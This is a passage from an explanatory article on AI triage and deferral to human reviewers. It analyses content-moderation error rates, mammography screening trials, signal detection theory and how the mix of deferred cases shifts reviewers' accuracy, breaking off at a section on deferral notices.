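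With the moderators that the platform reported for six languages, reviews would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets. They would have prevented much more in English, French and German than in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, where the effect was close to zero. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages studied would take about 21,700 moderators, or 7,200 if only one person reviewed each tweet.

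The simulation assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review. It includes the cost of three reviewers because people disagree about hate speech, but treats their joint decision as always right. If they recognised only 70% of the hateful tweets, weighted by exposure, the 24.5% would fall to about 17%. The simulation also assumes a constant rate of 100 tweets an hour, without accounting for the effects of fatigue and disturbing material.

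Harmless tweets that moderators remove by mistake don't count in the results either, and there could be many. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of hate scores, and only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so about one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful. Reviewers who caught 70% of those and wrongly removed 5% of the others would take down about three harmless tweets for every two hateful ones. They would be right on about 94% of the group, slightly less than the 95.5% they would get right if they left everything up.

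### Platforms' own error rates

Meta measures its mistakes by having people re-check samples of its enforcement decisions. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. This share, which Meta calls enforcement precision, does not count violations that moderators saw and left up.

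The reference labels come from people too. Meta acknowledges that these labelers sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two people label a sample and a third settle any disagreement.

Meta's figures don't show how often its moderators are wrong. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) combines wrong removals by automated systems and human reviewers in one count. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* compares the two on adult sexual solicitation, where AI systems found more than twice as many violations as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. That reduction is relative, so people's error rate could have been 2% or 20%.

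Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The percentage is tiny partly because the total includes hundreds of billions of items, most of which no moderator would have considered. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrong removals. The number of wrong removals then rose by over 100% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

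### Why appeals overstate or understate error

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. Users can also go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases whose content it could review between April 2025 and March 2026.

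The published percentages differ partly because they are shares of different things:

| Source | Percentage | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Less than 0.1% wrongly removed | All content in a quarter |
| Meta | Less than 10% wrong on Facebook, less than 13% on Instagram | All removals |
| European Commission | 30% reversed | Decisions that users appealed to the platform |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 59% overturned | Disputes in which the centre reviewed the content |

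The reversal rate on appeal can differ greatly from the error rate across all decisions, because users choose what to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. If 20% of the users with a wrongly removed post appeal, but only 2% of the others do, there will be 100 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. A perfect appeals team would reverse 34% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. If appealing then became easier and 10% of the users with a rightly removed post also appealed, the reversal rate would drop to about 10%, even though the moderators had made the same mistakes.

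The Appeals Centre's overturn rate depends heavily on the mix of disputes. Almost half of the cases it reviewed were about reported hate speech that platforms had left up, and it overturned 70% of those decisions (83% for TikTok, according to Courthouse News). Without that category, the overall rate would be 48% instead of 59%. The rate for suspended accounts was 35%. The centre also ruled for the user in 7,378 cases because the platform had not supplied the content. Counting these would raise the overall rate to 88%, but those rulings are not evidence of whether the original decisions were right.

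Reversal rates can also understate how often moderators are wrong. A harmful post that nobody reports can't lead to an appeal, and a user may accept a wrong removal because appealing seems pointless. Even a successful appeal doesn't prove that a moderator made a mistake, since software may have made the first decision or the person who reversed it may be wrong.

A platform could measure the selection effect by drawing two random samples, one from its deferred posts and one from all posts. Ordinary moderators would decide every post in both samples, including those that software normally handles alone, and experienced moderators would then decide the same posts without seeing the first decisions. None of these published figures comes from such a comparison.

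## Radiologists' accuracy on the scans that triage leaves them

Radiology has better data on the selection effect than content moderation does. Hospitals keep old scans and the radiologists' decisions on them, and later diagnoses show which patients were ill. Researchers can run a new AI system on those scans and check how accurately radiologists read the ones it would have left to them. Because radiologists originally read every scan, researchers can also compare that result with the radiologists' accuracy overall.

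### Three ways to divide the scans

In radiology, the AI may clear only the low-risk scans (risk-based triage) or decide every scan except those it is uncertain about (uncertainty-based deferral). The AI had a smaller role in the Swedish MASAI trial, where its score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

Using AI to clear low-risk scans suits screening because radiologists otherwise spend most of their time on healthy people. A Spanish trial called AITIC tested this with Transpara, a commercial system for mammograms. Two radiologists with AI support read each scan that Transpara did not rate low risk, and no radiologist read the others. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% with no clinical harm.

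Developers have tried the same approach on chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of how well software clears normal X-rays, but it does not cover how accurate radiologists are on the ones that remain. The software cleared between 15.0% and 99.8% of the X-rays, and the system that cleared 99.8% missed a third of the abnormal ones. Only two of the studies were prospective, meaning that they tested the software on new patients as they came in. The larger one, by Vasilev's own group, supposedly produced no false alarms. But the published counts treat every X-ray that the software did not clear as abnormal. That would make 45% of the X-rays abnormal, while the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%.

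### Old readings, sorted by a new score

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures on radiologists in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They scored 114,229 screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, dating from 2006 to 2023, with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. They counted a scan as positive if a tissue test confirmed cancer within 12 months.

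With a threshold of 0.20, the AI would have cleared 85,220 scans and left 29,009 to radiologists. The published counts give the following results, where a radiologist's "positive" is a recall, meaning that the woman comes back for more tests:

| | All scans | Left to radiologists | Cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 114,229 | 29,009 | 85,220 |
| Cancers | 864 | 641 | 223 |
| Prevalence | 0.76% | 2.2% | 0.26% |
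| Radiologists' sensitivity | 82.9% | 89.7% | 63.2% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 91.9% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| Radiologists' accuracy | 91.8% | 88.1% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no cancer" | 99.2% | 97.8% | 99.7% |

The radiologists made these decisions before there was any triage, so triage can't have changed how they read the scans. The columns differ only because they cover different scans.

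Radiologists were 3.7 points less accurate on the scans left to them than on all scans, and almost 10 points less accurate than if they had always answered "no cancer". Nearly all of the drop from their accuracy on all scans came from false alarms, and they caught a larger share of the cancers than they did across all scans. Cancer was more common in the remaining scans, at 2.2%, but this had little effect on accuracy. At their usual sensitivity and specificity, radiologists would still have been right on 91.7% of them.

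On the scans that the AI leaves them, radiologists' accuracy therefore rises by about 7 points for women with cancer and falls by about 4 points for healthy women. Among women with cancer, the AI leaves the scans where the cancer is easier to see. Among healthy women, it leaves the scans that look suspicious, which tend to look suspicious to radiologists too. Healthy women make up 98% of the scans left to radiologists, so overall accuracy falls even though radiologists do better on cancers.

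Overall accuracy would be just as misleading about the whole system. If the AI had cleared its 85,220 scans and the radiologists had made the same decisions on the others, accuracy would have risen from 91.8% to 96.8%, because 5,803 healthy women would have avoided a recall. But 141 women whose cancer a radiologist had caught would have received a normal result, lowering sensitivity from 82.9% to 66.6%.

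Some of those 141 cancers may have been invisible to the AI, because Mirai can read only two-dimensional mammograms. Part of the group also had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, and radiologists used those images when available.

Norwegian data show the same pattern in a programme where two radiologists read each scan. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) used Transpara to score 99,489 scans from 1 to 10. Screening had found 617 of the 704 cancers (88%) among scans that scored 10, and 71 of the 179 (40%) among the rest. If the AI had cleared every scan with a score of 5 or less, radiologists would have had 55% fewer scans to read, and the programme would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers it found.

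The Norwegian study counted a cancer as missed if it appeared within two years of a negative result, so some of these cancers may not have been visible, or even present, at the time of the scan. Longer follow-up adds more such cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a study of Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service, follow-up lasted 39 months and the first reader's sensitivity was only 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for the AI. The programmes also differ in other ways, so these figures don't show that radiologists in San Francisco are twice as good as those in England.

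### Two thresholds and an untested assumption

Bernstein and colleagues chose 0.20 because it maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. At that threshold, the AI keeps 74% of the cancers and clears 75% of the healthy women. J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but in this group one percentage point of sensitivity is about 9 women with cancer, while one point of specificity is about 1,134 healthy women. Maximising J therefore means accepting up to about 131 more healthy scans to read in order to keep one more cancer, a trade-off that a hospital might well reject.

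Their other threshold, 0.05, is meant to leave the total number of missed cancers no higher than before. The calculation starts with the cancers that the AI clears and leaves out those that radiologists had missed as well, since triage makes no difference to them. It then gives credit for any extra cancers that radiologists would find among the scans they still read:

net cancers lost = cancers cleared that radiologists had found − *s* × cancers kept that radiologists had missed

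Here *s* is the share of previously missed cancers that radiologists would now catch. At 0.20, the AI clears 141 cancers that radiologists had found and leaves them 66 that they had missed. If *s* is 30%, radiologists recover 20 of the 66, for a net loss of 121. At 0.05, the AI clears 30 cancers that radiologists had found and leaves them 129 that they had missed. Recovering 30% of those would produce a net gain of about 9 cancers.

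The 30% is an assumption, as the paper makes clear, and no one has tested it. The published counts also show what *s* would have to be for triage to break even:

| Threshold | Scans cleared | Cancers cleared that radiologists had found | Cancers kept that radiologists had missed | Share of misses they would need to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
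| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At a threshold of 0.20, the system would still lose 75 cancers even if radiologists caught every cancer they had previously missed. At 0.03, radiologists would hardly have to improve, but triage would reduce their reading by only a fifth.

Radiologists may improve somewhat because they would have fewer scans to read and because higher prevalence tends to make readers more willing to call a scan positive, though that also produces more false alarms. But they can't find cancers that aren't visible on the scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers (those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds) had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If the same were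 true in San Francisco, catching 30% of the missed cancers would mean catching nearly every one that was plainly visible. The share is probably higher among scans that an AI scores highly, so the 30% assumption isn't absurd, but it may be optimistic.

To settle it, Bernstein and colleagues propose having radiologists read the same scans with and without triage, at several thresholds.

### When the AI decides how many radiologists read

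MASAI, the strongest test so far of AI triage in practice, randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Lång and colleagues reported interim results for about 80,000 women. In the AI group, only scans with the top Transpara score of 10 went to two radiologists. The readers could see the score and, after a first look at scans scored 8 or higher, could also see marks on suspicious areas.

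| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 (one radiologist) | 36,815 | 440 | 36 | 8% |
| 10 (two radiologists) | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 50% |
| Highest scores within the 10s | 490 | 189 | 136 | 72% |

As in San Francisco, radiologists raised false alarms more often for healthy women whose scans the AI rated high. Among women in whom they found no cancer, they recalled about 7.8% of those with a score of 10 and 1.1% of those with lower scores.

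Radiologists were less accurate than guessing the same answer every time on scans with scores of 1 to 9, exactly as accurate on scans with a score of 10, and 17 points more accurate on the 490 highest-scoring scans. These differences largely reflect how common cancer was in each group. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10, and about one for every 1,000 women with a lower score.

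Radiologists were told to recall all of those 490 women except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39%. The interim results can't show whether they were right not to recall the other 301, because that depends on how many later developed cancer.

The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), at least partly answer that for the trial as a whole. Among 105,915 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by the trial's standard, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings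 to do with AI.

Sensitivity in such a trial is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Finding more cancers at screening can therefore raise sensitivity even if interval cancers fall only slightly. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If screening with AI had found only 5.0, but the AI group had kept its lower rate of interval cancers, sensitivity would have been about 76%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening. Earlier detection may well have helped many of those women, but some of the tumours might never have caused harm.

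MASAI simultaneously changed the number of readers, the information they saw and the order in which they worked. Its results show that the whole procedure did well, but they don't show how much of the result came from radiologists reading high-risk scans better.

### What radiologists did when the AI disagreed

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, gives more detail about individual disagreements. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each scan, and each could choose whether to use AI-supported software.

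The software tagged 59% of the scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before they began. When the software rated a scan very suspicious, the radiologist first read it without help. An alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if they called the scan normal, and they could then change their decision or reject the alert.

This happened with 2,233 scans, all of which a radiologist had just called normal. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 9% of the women in this set had cancer, compared with 0.64% diagnosed in the whole AI group.

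Radiologists could disagree with the AI in the other direction too, by sending a scan with a "normal" tag to a consensus conference. The two kinds of disagreement had very different results:

| Disagreement | Scans | Recalls | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist said normal, then accepted the AI's alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |
| AI said normal, but the scan went to a conference | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |

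The AI was therefore usually the better judge of the scans it was most confident about. But those 20 cancers are a reason to be careful about clearing "normal" scans unread. Twenty is also only a minimum for the number the AI missed, because the study did not yet have the years of follow-up that would reveal cancers everyone missed.

For the same reason, no one knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those scans could show cancers that the radiologists dismissed twice. Eisemann and colleagues count the 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, but the second radiologist may have spotted a few of them anyway.

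Overall, PRAIM estimated that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, with a slightly lower recall rate when they used AI. But the study was not randomised, and some radiologists read the "normal" scans in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the group without AI. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model corrected for this habit.

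The researchers also estimated that if no one had read the "normal" scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each of those scans, compared with 99 seconds on each scan that set off an alert, so skipping the "normal" scans would reduce total reading time by a smaller percentage than it would reduce the number of scans read.

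### When the AI refers only the scans it is unsure of

The software in PRAIM grew out of an earlier proposal for uncertainty-based deferral. In 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues at Vara, the German company that makes the software, tested a system that classified clearly normal and clearly suspicious mammograms and left the uncertain ones to a radiologist. They used almost 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the approach could reduce the workload by as much as 70%. Radiologists and AI together also did better than either alone. A year later, Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to learn the AI scores at which a clinician is more likely than the AI to be right.

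These retrospective studies, like that of Bernstein and colleagues, tested deferral on readings that radiologists had made in ordinary practice. Their results therefore reflect the selection effect, but not any change in how radiologists would read if their queue contained only uncertain scans.

*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, comes closer to showing how accurately doctors judge the uncertain cases themselves. The study used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 doctors assessed each patient, and the reference labels came from laboratory examination of the tissue, which avoids judging doctors against other doctors.

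Doctors made more errors on cases where the model was less certain, but the model's error rate rose faster, so doctors were more accurate than the model at low certainty. Deferral works in this situation even though the deferred cases are also harder for doctors. Past a certain point, sending doctors more cases made the combined system worse, because the model was more accurate on the additional cases.

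The combined system did best when doctors took 5% of the cases under one measure of certainty and 40% under another. Images from unfamiliar hospitals or ultrasound machines required more referrals. For unfamiliar machines, the best combined systems beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone by about 4% on the F1 score, while using a quarter of the doctors' time. The researchers chose the best settings using the same patients they reported results for, so a hospital that had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

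### Helping the radiologist or choosing between the two

If the AI has already analysed a scan, showing the radiologist its prediction might help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, none of which the AI had. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference labels.

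The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average error by 4%.

Two opposite effects cancelled out in the average. When the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, its prediction helped radiologists. When its prediction was in the middle range, radiologists who saw it did worse than those who didn't. An uncertainty-based rule would defer these middle-range scans, so a hospital that includes the AI's prediction when it sends them to radiologists may be making the radiologists less accurate on cases that are already hard.

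To explain why extra information could do harm, the researchers compared radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Someone who combines two pieces of evidence correctly works out

log posterior odds = own log odds + log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, given what they have already seen

The last part of the formula matters because the radiologist's reading and the AI's score come from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks disease is 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI gives a score that is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If the score were independent evidence, the odds would double to 3 to 1, or 75%. But if the score reflects only the same shadow, it adds no information and the estimate should stay at 60%.

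Radiologists in the experiment behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, and they also gave it too little weight. In the example, a radiologist who gave it half weight would arrive at about 68%, still too high. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight would do no harm by itself, because it would only make the radiologist move too little in the right direction.

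Agarwal and colleagues then worked out the best way to handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Giving the radiologist AI assistance was rarely best. It would have been best for many more patients if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, so training might make assistance more useful.

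These results seem to conflict with MASAI and PRAIM, where screening with AI support found more cancers. Part of the reason may be that the chest X-ray model is older and the reference labels are expert opinions. The AI support also worked differently in PRAIM, where the software did not classify scans when its confidence was low and showed alerts only after the radiologist had reached a decision. That is close to what Agarwal and colleagues would recommend, since the radiologists in their study benefited mainly from confident predictions.

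### Second readers and consensus meetings

Long before AI, breast screening dealt with difficult scans through double reading. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting or a third reader settles disagreements. One analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that a second reader detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Because that gain is modest for twice the reading, MASAI kept the second reader only for scans with high scores.

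A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. In Germany and Norway, the two radiologists who read a scan don't see each other's decisions. In the part of Sweden where the MASAI trial took place, the second radiologist normally sees the first one's decision, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

AI can also serve as the second reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were within the trial's margin for being no worse. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the trial also added AI to two radiologists. Any scan above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had called it normal. This combination did better than two radiologists alone.

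Consensus meetings exist largely to prevent false alarms, and most of the scans they review don't lead to a recall. In PRAIM, 54,337 scans went to a consensus meeting and 36% led to a recall. The great majority of the women not recalled were healthy, but some probably had cancer. In Norway, where a scan goes to a meeting if either radiologist finds anything suspicious, Bergan and colleagues found that 87 of the 195 interval cancers had received the highest AI score on the screening mammogram that radiologists had cleared. The published figures don't separate cancers that both radiologists overlooked from those that a meeting dismissed.

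*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) directly examines cancers that human reviewers dismissed. When AI replaced the second reader, people at arbitration (the step that settles disagreements) overruled it on 93 scans from women who turned out to have cancer. The original screening had caught 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next round, and 52 were found only at the next screening.

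Not all 93 cases were plain human error. Experts had marked the true position of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had pointed to the wrong place. A reader who checked that place could correctly find nothing suspicious there and still miss the cancer. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer but also marked other areas, which may have made its warning less believable. In 24 cases, it had marked only the cancer and people still overruled it. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

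Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the scans that went to arbitration. Readers normally check old images to see whether anything has changed, so they may have judged some slow-growing cancers harmless because they looked the same as before.

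## How the mix of deferred cases and the deferral notice change judgement

The San Francisco radiologists read their scans before any AI had sorted them. A radiologist who works through a sorted queue might read the same scan differently, because more of the scans around it show cancer or because a message says that the AI was unsure. Any such change adds to the selection effect:

accuracy in the queue − usual accuracy = selection effect + average change in accuracy on the same cases

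To measure this change, researchers have people judge the same cases in different mixes or with different messages.

### Why the best cut-off depends on prevalence

In signal detection theory, how well a reviewer can tell positive cases from negative ones is separate from how readily the reviewer answers "positive". Each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is positive, such as how suspicious a shadow looks. Positive cases give more evidence on average than negative ones, but some negative cases look worse than some positive ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′. A reviewer with a higher *d*′ makes fewer false positive and false negative errors.

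The reviewer also needs a cut-off, the amount of evidence above which they answer "positive". A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms and more misses without changing *d*′.

To find the best cut-off, suppose that a certain appearance is *L* times as common among positive cases as among negative ones. *L* is its likelihood ratio. If the prevalence in the queue is *p*, the odds that a case with this appearance is positive are *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*). Answering "positive" has the lower expected cost when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. That happens when

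*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, *L* has to exceed 99 at a prevalence of 1%, but only 9 at 10%. The table shows what this means for an imaginary reviewer with a *d*′ of 2, if the evidence follows a normal distribution for each kind of case:

| Prevalence | Best cut-off (likelihood ratio) | Positives missed | False alarms among negatives | Accuracy |
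|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 9 | 54% | 1.8% | 93% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 0.05% | 99% |

At 1% prevalence, the most accurate policy misses nine out of ten positives. That makes it unsuitable for cancer screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off drops to about 5, and the reviewer misses 42% of positives. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off is 1, the same as in a balanced queue where the two errors are equally bad.

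Deferral can change the prevalence a great deal. Suppose that 1% of a forum's comments are toxic, while half of those in its uncertainty-based queue are. A moderator with a *d*′ of 2 who kept the cut-off that suits the whole forum would be right on only 55% of the queue, compared with 84% at the best cut-off for it. (In practice, *d*′ would probably be lower in the queue too, because the cases are harder.)

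### Missing what is rare

When positives are rare, people become less willing to report one and so miss more of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) report in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

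In a later model by Wolfe and Van Wert, people miss more targets when targets are rare because they want more evidence before they call something a target and because they give up searching sooner. Some misses in the laboratory may only be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who keep answering "absent" can get into the habit of pressing that key and respond too quickly when a target appears.

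*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough summary of these experiments, is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition in which 40% to 60% of images had a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. People's cut-offs were about 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect, while *d*′ did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data, so the true average may be lower.

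In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the effect in a working hospital. They took 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, put false names and dates of birth on them, and slipped them into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, so the prevalence was 50%.

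| | In normal work (about 1% cancer) | In the test session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among healthy women | 20% | 27% |

In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Accidental responses can't explain this difference, because the radiologists were filing reports and marking lesion locations. The difference in false alarms between normal work and the test session was small enough to be due to chance.

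A stricter cut-off may not explain all of the difference either. The published rates imply a *d*′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the test session. If only the cut-off had moved, reducing misses to 12% would have raised false alarms to about 42%. The radiologists may have searched more carefully in the test, or the gap may be due to chance, since normal work included only 50 of the healthy scans, each read by one radiologist. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the prevalence, but they argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when they believed they were reading real patients' scans.

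Bernstein and colleagues assumed that, after triage, radiologists would find 30% of the cancers that they had previously missed. The rise in prevalence alone seems unlikely to produce that improvement, because triage changes prevalence much less than Evans and colleagues' experiment did. At the 0.05 threshold in Bernstein and colleagues' study, the published counts imply that prevalence would rise only from 0.76% to about 1.1%. If misses and false alarms count equally, the best cut-off would fall from a likelihood ratio of 131 to 89, compared with a fall from 99 to 1 between Evans and colleagues' two conditions. The meta-analysis also found that smaller differences in prevalence produced smaller shifts.

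In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was also larger when people were told after each image whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which may teach people how rare targets are. Moderators and radiologists seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the effect on their work.

When people sort items into categories, removing feedback can even reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who got no feedback began to put more borderline items in a category when it became rare.

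### Galaxies and the opposite effect

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran the first direct test of how the mix of cases a system defers affects the people who receive them. They began by examining which cases three standard methods defer: uncertainty-based deferral, Raghu and colleagues' comparison of predicted human and model errors, and a method that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

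In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all test X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If pneumothorax was as rare in the test images as in training, it still made up only about 12% to 15% of the queue. The queue would then have had a more even mix of X-rays with and without a pneumothorax than the full test set.

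The researchers produced lopsided queues by removing most examples of one class from the training data of three other datasets. With galaxy photographs, that class's share of the queue rose from about half to around 90% under two of the methods and to 67% under the third. With tweets that might contain hate speech, it rose from about half to 90% or more under all three. The researchers changed only the training data, so the class was rare in training but still common when the model made decisions. A real system could have the same problem if, for example, its developers trained it on old posts and a new kind of post then became popular.

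The researchers then recruited people through Prolific to classify galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. A non-smooth galaxy has visible structure, such as spiral arms. The analysis covers 226 people, who each judged 150 galaxies that one of the methods had deferred and received no feedback. One group saw equal numbers of the two kinds, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth ones. All three groups saw images from the same two pools of 135, so the groups differed in the mix but not in how hard the images of each kind were.

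| Mix | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | About 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | About 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others.) In both lopsided groups, people did worse on the common kind and better on the rare kind, the reverse of the prevalence effect. Their overall accuracy was also far below the 90% they would have got by always giving the more common answer.

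The published rates give a *d*′ between 1.2 and 1.4 in all three groups, so people could tell smooth from non-smooth galaxies about equally well in each. But their cut-off shifted in the wrong direction. People answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time in the group where 90% of galaxies were smooth, and "non-smooth" about 60% of the time in the group where 90% were non-smooth.

The main statistical test found no significant effect of the group on accuracy, despite a drop of 10 points in overall accuracy, because it gave the two kinds of galaxy equal weight. With equal weighting, average accuracy is about 75% for the balanced group, 74% for the mostly smooth group and 72% for the mostly non-smooth group. Overall accuracy falls because people made more mistakes on the kind of galaxy that filled 90% of their queue. The test did find a very clear interaction, meaning that the effect of the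 mix depended on the kind of galaxy. Another model, which left out the kind of galaxy, found a difference between the groups.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a roughly even mix and became suspicious when the same answer kept coming up. In multiple-choice exams, a run of correct answers in the same position can similarly make students change an answer that was right. People were told that an AI had deferred these 150 images, but not what the mix would be. They were also given six example images of each kind, which may have encouraged them to expect equal numbers.

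As evidence, the researchers examined the times people switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, but not the balanced one, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers. They describe this analysis as exploratory, not conclusive.

The same pattern could appear even if people paid no attention to runs. In a mostly smooth queue, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth", so it usually ends with a switch to "non-smooth". That switch is usually wrong because few of the galaxies are non-smooth. If each answer were independent of the one before, then at the published rates about 59% of switches would be right after a single answer, but only 39% after a run of five. In the balanced group, run length would make almost no difference. The researchers' model allowed for differences between people and images, which might remove some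 of this effect but probably not all of it.

Another possible explanation is the reversal that Caruso and colleagues describe. People who rarely saw a non-smooth galaxy and received no feedback may have begun to count faint irregularities as structure. Accuracy stayed level across the three blocks of 50 images, so whatever caused the shift probably took hold early. Either explanation would make the galaxy volunteers a poor guide to experienced radiologists, who know that cancer is rare and have settled ideas of what it looks like. The volunteers may be more like annotators or new moderators, who start a queue without knowing its mix of cases and seldom learn whether they were right.

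### What a deferral notice changes

A system can defer a case to a reviewer with or without a notice that the AI declined to decide. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared these options in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. The task was to say whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many of the animals were distant, camouflaged or only partly in view.

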